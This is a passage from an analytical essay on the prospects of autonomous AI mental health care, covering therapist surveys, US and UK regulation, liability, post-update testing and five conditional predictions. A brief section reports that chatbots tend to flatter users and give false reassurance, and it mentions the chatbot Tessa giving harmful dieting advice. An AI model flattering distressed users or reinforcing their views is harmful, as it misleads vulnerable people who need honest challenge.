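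The sample was small, and the researchers recruited part of it through their own contacts, but the therapists' conditions would rule out autonomous AI therapy however well it performed. Kuta and colleagues cite a study in which therapists tried to tell transcripts of human therapy from chatbot transcripts and were right only 53.9% of the time, little better than guessing. Therapists who could not tell the difference might still object that nobody was responsible for the chatbot's patient.

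### Regulators and legislators

The US FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The examples it discussed included a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. The committee advises the agency and cannot approve products. At the time, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than a thousand entries, but the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Chatbots sold as wellness products do not need to be on the list.

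Several states acted sooner. Illinois passed the best-known law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. It forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, and for some supporting tasks if they review the results, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had passed a similar restriction two months earlier.

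Illinois controls who may offer therapy, while a California law enacted in October 2025 regulates companion chatbots that people may use for emotional support, whether or not a company calls them therapy. Since January 2026, the law has required companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind known minors that they are talking to AI. People harmed by a violation can sue.

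Slingshot AI complained to users in Illinois that the state's law banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest, but its objection has some merit, because people in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about their depression, and ChatGPT did about as well as the specialised product in the ChatMind trial. Supporters of the law can answer that people who see the word "therapist" reasonably expect training, confidentiality and someone to complain to, and that a state should not let a company use the word without providing them.

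The United Kingdom is still working out how to judge these products. On November 23, 2026, the MHRA and NICE, England's guideline body, opened the AI in Mental Health Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for studying what evidence and safeguards AI mental health products should need. NICE will test evaluation methods in a separate unit, without affecting its live decisions, so a product's admission to the Airlock is not a recommendation. The MHRA also noted that some chatbots may count as medical devices and others may not, so British users cannot assume that a regulator has examined any particular chatbot.

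### Who pays and who refers

AI therapy has no regular payer like the Swedish regions that fund guided ICBT. Users pay for subscriptions, or investors cover the cost of free versions. Medicare's billing codes for digital mental health treatment do not cover chatbots sold as wellness products. Dartmouth College funded the Therabot trial.

The NHS has come closer to routine use of AI in therapy by keeping the therapist. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* describes 244 patients in five NHS talking therapy services, some of whom used Limbic Care between group CBT sessions. Clinicians still provided the treatment, which the researchers said was in line with medical device rules. The AI's role resembles that of the program in guided ICBT, and a clinician is still responsible for the treatment.

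Offering a chatbot to patients who are waiting for a therapist may be harder. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa, an older AI chatbot, among people referred to talking therapy in London. The researchers invited 625 patients and 99 agreed to take part. Of the 76 who were randomised, 30 dropped out. Depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

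## Do these histories predict what will happen with autonomous AI care?

These histories are mostly about human care at a distance, so they are a better guide to how insurers, regulators and courts will treat autonomous AI than to whether clinicians and patients will come to trust it. Many therapists expected video to spoil therapy and changed their minds once they had used it. Doubts about autonomous AI might fade in the same way, though therapists using video were still treating patients themselves.

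### The case for expecting the same pattern

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued from the history of telemedicine that hypothetical concerns, such as imperfect diagnoses and weaker personal relationships, either disappear as the technology improves or stop mattering as public norms change. It said that benefits, such as telemedicine's value to prisoners and schoolchildren, are harder to foresee, and concluded that openness to new technology is beneficial in the long run.

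Several of the histories support this view. Psychiatrists in Boston who treated patients over television in the 1960s, and therapists in internet clinics decades later, expected distance to weaken their bond with patients, but many found it stronger than they had expected. AI also improves much faster than television did, so a fault that doctors find today may be gone within a year.

The institutions are also largely the same. Medicare decides what to pay for, the FDA authorises devices, state legislatures decide who may practise medicine, and courts decide who compensates an injured patient. They have already fitted one autonomous system, the eye test IDx-DR, into their ordinary rules. It has a billing code, a place in diabetes guidelines and a maker that accepts liability.

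But R Street drew its lesson from a technology that succeeded. Psychologists worried that people would not finish self-help books, and decades later most people still stopped using self-help apps within weeks.

Therapists had reservations even about video therapy. *Psychotherapists' Challenges With Online Therapy During COVID-19* (Békés, Aafjes-van Doorn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,257 therapists in March and April 2020, and 320 of them again three months later. The table shows how many of those 320 reported each difficulty.

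| Difficulty with online therapy | Start of pandemic | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection with patients | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| Patients' privacy | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| Therapist's own boundaries and workspace | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| Distraction during sessions | 57.5% | 63.4% |
| Technical problems | 68.8% | 79.7% |

Therapists who had trouble connecting with patients at the start tended to have a lower opinion of online therapy three months later. Three months is a short time, and *Therapist-Reported Differences between Teletherapy via Phone and via Videoconferencing* reports that attitudes improved during the pandemic. But *Psychotherapists’ Ethical Dilemmas Regarding Online and Face-to-Face Psychotherapy During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that some therapists still doubted that online therapy worked as well as face-to-face therapy, despite trials showing that it did.

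### What six psychologists learned from video

Parri and colleagues' interviews with six psychologists help explain how such doubts fade. The interviews took place between May and July 2021, about a year after the pandemic had forced the psychologists to work by video. One had expected mainly young clients but saw people of all ages. Another doubted that a trauma treatment based on eye movements could work online, then found that tapping was a "really so super effective" substitute for following a target on the screen.

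The psychologists also learned to separate the problems of video from those of the pandemic. Some clients made slow progress because lockdown kept them from practising in everyday situations, which would have hindered in-person therapy too. One psychologist found it harder to build a relationship in person, with masks and distancing, than by video. But all of them found video sessions more demanding, and one described how awful it was when the picture froze while a client was upset.

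These psychologists learned to do their own job through a screen. They noticed what was going wrong and found ways around it, which an autonomous system would have to do without them. Parri and colleagues fear that clinicians will carry this lesson over to AI, because they think people form a general picture of "digital therapy" from the kind they already know. In the version they submitted in April 2026, *Therapist Scepticism and Adaptation to Teletherapy Under Enforced Uptake*, they warned against assuming from the success of video that "automating the therapeutic agent is equivalent or safe". The published version says more mildly that automation may not preserve the same mechanisms of care.

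Six interviews conducted before ChatGPT are weak evidence about AI, and Parri and colleagues call their comments on it conjectural. But the warning does not depend on the sample size. For example, the Ontario telepsychiatry trial used the same psychiatrists in both groups, so its results cannot predict what would happen without them.

### Who answers for a mistake

Software cannot lose a medical licence, as a doctor who prescribes carelessly by video can. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) reported that, as of August 2025, no company offering a chatbot would accept medical or legal responsibility for treating people with mental illness. One company with a model built specifically for therapy told users in crisis that they were not allowed to use it.

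One reply is to license the software. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) raised this possibility in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* for AI that does a clinician's work. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel applied it to systems that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. They argued that the shortage of doctors makes such systems urgently needed. A licence would give regulators something to suspend, and a company can accept liability without one, as IDx had already done. Legislators could therefore close this gap, though few have.

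European law partly settles who is liable when AI care causes harm. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, explain that the European Union's revised product liability rules cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. Patients must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can sometimes presume a defect if a company withholds evidence. The rules do not settle who is at fault if a hospital uses a sound product badly, and the European Commission has dropped a proposal that would have made such claims easier.

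Keeping a clinician nominally in charge may not solve the problem either. Madeira and colleagues cite research showing that people rely too much on automated advice, especially when they are short of time or their institution has endorsed the system. A clinician could then take the blame for a decision that the software had in effect made. There is little direct evidence of this in psychiatry.

### Software that changes after testing

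A company can quickly replace a tested product, as happened with the chatbot Tessa. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104-0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025) points out that it is hard to say which changes call for a new test. Moving a therapy tool from one generation of a language model to the next probably does. A small update that alters the tool's choice of words might also matter, and the company that makes the tool may not control such updates.

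Treatment by human therapists changes too. Szoke and colleagues note that psychologists revise the manuals for established therapies without running new trials. Software has an advantage because a company can cheaply repeat the same tests after every update.

The FDA is considering rules based on this advantage. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes the idea as a "competency-based approach". The fullest account is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared and wants less testing before sale. It describes three stages:

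1. The maker runs a large number of automated tests on the finished product. These cover matters such as spotting emergencies, calculating doses and staying within its role.
2. Clinicians check how it performs in more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean past cases, actors playing patients or a full trial.
3. After release, the maker repeats the tests and independent clinicians review a sample of real cases.

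The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could get useful products to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. None of this is policy yet, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could be months or years away.

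Repeated testing works only if the tests include the right questions. Nightly tests might have caught Tessa's harmful advice before a user did, but only if someone had thought to include questions about dieting.

### One error, many patients

Suppose a flaw makes one prescription renewal in 10,000 dangerous. A doctor with that flaw who renews 2,000 prescriptions a year would make the error about once in five years. A system with the same flaw that renews a million prescriptions a year would make it 100 times a year. If 500 such doctors shared the flaw, together they would do as much harm, but doctors trained in different places are less likely to make the same mistake.

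On the other hand, a company that finds the flaw can correct it everywhere at once, while 500 doctors would each have to change their habits. It can also look for flaws without putting patients at risk. One method in the FDA's paper is to run the AI on real cases and record its decisions, but hide them from the people giving care. A company could compare the AI's decisions with doctors' on 30,000 renewals this way, far more than the early phases of Utah's pilot covered. The method works less well for therapy, because what a patient writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply.

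Another advantage of AI care is that a chatbot's maker can keep a complete record of every conversation. With crisis lines, researchers had to listen in on calls to learn that helpers often failed to ask about suicide. But outsiders can learn from a chatbot's records only if the company shares them, and sharing such intimate records can damage trust, as it did for Crisis Text Line.

### Use before approval, and the tendency to please

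Video visits became common only after Medicare changed its rules, and ICBT grew inside public clinics. Chatbots have spread more like self-help books and apps. GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* reported in November 2026 that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

The history of apps suggests that heavy use of AI will not lead to acceptance, but Torous and Cipriani see AI as different. One large health system offered apps to more than a third of a million patients, and few clinicians or patients used them much. By contrast, patients already turn to chatbots for emotional support, even though the chatbots weren't designed for it, and many clinicians let AI take notes during appointments. Clinicians who use AI every day may be more willing to recommend it, though trusting software to write notes is very different from trusting it to treat someone.

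Popularity is especially weak evidence of quality when a system is good at pleasing people. GAO notes that chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce their views, and that no single setting turns this off. A user who wants reassurance may rate a chatbot highly for giving it, even when a good therapist would have challenged them. Prosecutors' account of easy stimulant prescriptions at the online company Done suggests that human clinicians can have the same fault. Testers can measure how readily a chatbot gives in to pressure, and the FDA's proposed tests cover whether it resists emotional manipulation and avoids false reassurance. But developers have a commercial reason to keep users happy, so outsiders would need to check the results.

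### What would count as good evidence

Torous and Cipriani expect AI to move from general wellness into health care as it gains access to medical records and becomes part of clinics' work. They expect treatment by AI to need the most evidence and regulation, and do not think better technology will be enough. They criticised the Therabot trial for comparing the chatbot with a waitlist, because "almost anything is superior to a waitlist control". They suggested a harder comparison with a chatbot that only discusses the weather. If both helped equally, the benefit might come from talking to any chatbot. In a later trial, ChatGPT and a specialised therapy chatbot had similar results, which makes this possibility more urgent to test.

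Szoke and colleagues proposed judging AI therapy by the standards psychology applies to human therapy. In 1998 the psychologists Dianne Chambless and Steven Hollon defined a "well-established" treatment as one that at least two independent randomised trials, or strong studies of individual cases, had shown to be as good as or better than an established treatment. A treatment with only one trial, or with trials from only one team, was "possibly efficacious". The adapted version for AI has four requirements:

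- At least two trials or strong case studies show that the AI is as good as or better than an established treatment, with no harmful effects.
- Expert clinicians judge that it does what it is meant to do in 80–100% of sampled conversations.
- The developer states which patients and settings the trials covered.
- The tool complies with privacy, consent and other laws.

The Therabot trial would not meet the first requirement, because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list rather than a treatment. The requirement to test each tool resembles what Gerald Rosen wanted for self-help books. The 80% threshold comes from research on human therapists and is too low for dangerous situations. A chatbot could fail in 60 of 300 sampled conversations and still pass, which might be tolerable for a daily mood check but not for replies to suicidal people. Two ordinary trials would also be too small to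 rule out rare harms.

Illinois's law bans AI from conducting therapy, no matter how strong the evidence that it works. Szoke and colleagues think a tool with strong evidence should eventually be available to patients who consent. They also note that the law has no explicit exemption for research, which could discourage the trials needed to produce that evidence.

### Five conditional predictions

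The histories support five predictions through 2030. These predictions assume that payers will still want evidence and someone to hold responsible, and that no emergency like the pandemic will force them to change the rules quickly.

| Prediction | Sign to watch | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Payers will cover AI treatment under a clinician's supervision before autonomous AI treatment | New Medicare billing codes and NHS contracts | A major payer covers an autonomous AI treatment before any supervised version |
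| Autonomous AI will gain acceptance for narrow tasks before open-ended therapy | FDA authorisations and guideline recommendations | Open-ended AI therapy gains regular payment before autonomous prescription renewal does |
| Clinics will adopt autonomous AI faster where payment and liability rules are clear | State licensing laws and Medicare payment tests | Clinics in states without such rules adopt it just as fast |
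| Popularity alone will not make general chatbots an accepted treatment | Guidelines that name a general chatbot | A major guideline body recommends one without a randomised trial |
| Clinicians' opinions will improve more for supervised AI than for autonomous AI | Repeated surveys that ask about each separately | Opinions of autonomous AI improve as much or more |

The first prediction rests mainly on ICBT, which health services accepted more readily with a therapist than without one. According to Innolitics, the FDA has also cleared UpDoc, a device based on a language model, for a narrow task under a clinician's supervision. IDx-DR gained a billing code even though it works without supervision, but it only tests for a disease. Supervision could lose its appeal if it made care worse, which Emanuel thinks may happen as AI becomes more accurate (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

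Telemedicine's history is the main reason to expect autonomous AI care to gain acceptance for narrow tasks first. Radiology and stroke care adopted telemedicine long before most of medicine did, partly because researchers could check whether a particular decision was right. A prescription renewal is easier to check in this way than months of conversation. The public already uses chatbots widely for open-ended conversations, so this prediction is about acceptance rather than use.

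Payment and liability are likely to determine how quickly autonomous AI care spreads. Telemedicine use fell when Medicare coverage lapsed, and Pear Therapeutics failed after insurers declined to pay for its apps. ALEC's model bill would make autonomous AI a recognised type of health care provider, with state-funded payment. The Cicero Institute's bill would forbid regulators to protect the economic interests of human clinicians. If only some states pass such laws, researchers could compare how quickly clinics adopt AI in states with and without them. The laws may have little effect, because clinics were slow to adopt IDx-DR even after Medicare set a price for it. AI may also become so cheap that patients pay for it themselves, as they do for Doctronic's $4 prescription renewals.

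The prediction about popularity comes from self-help apps, which gained millions of users without convincing insurers or guideline writers. This prediction is more likely to be wrong if the makers of general chatbots seek medical approval, because they have far more money for trials than Woebot or Pear had.

The prediction about clinicians' opinions is the least certain because it extends the findings of Parri and colleagues to a technology they did not study and assumes that clinicians will judge supervised and autonomous AI separately. Good experiences with supervised AI could also make clinicians more confident in autonomous AI.
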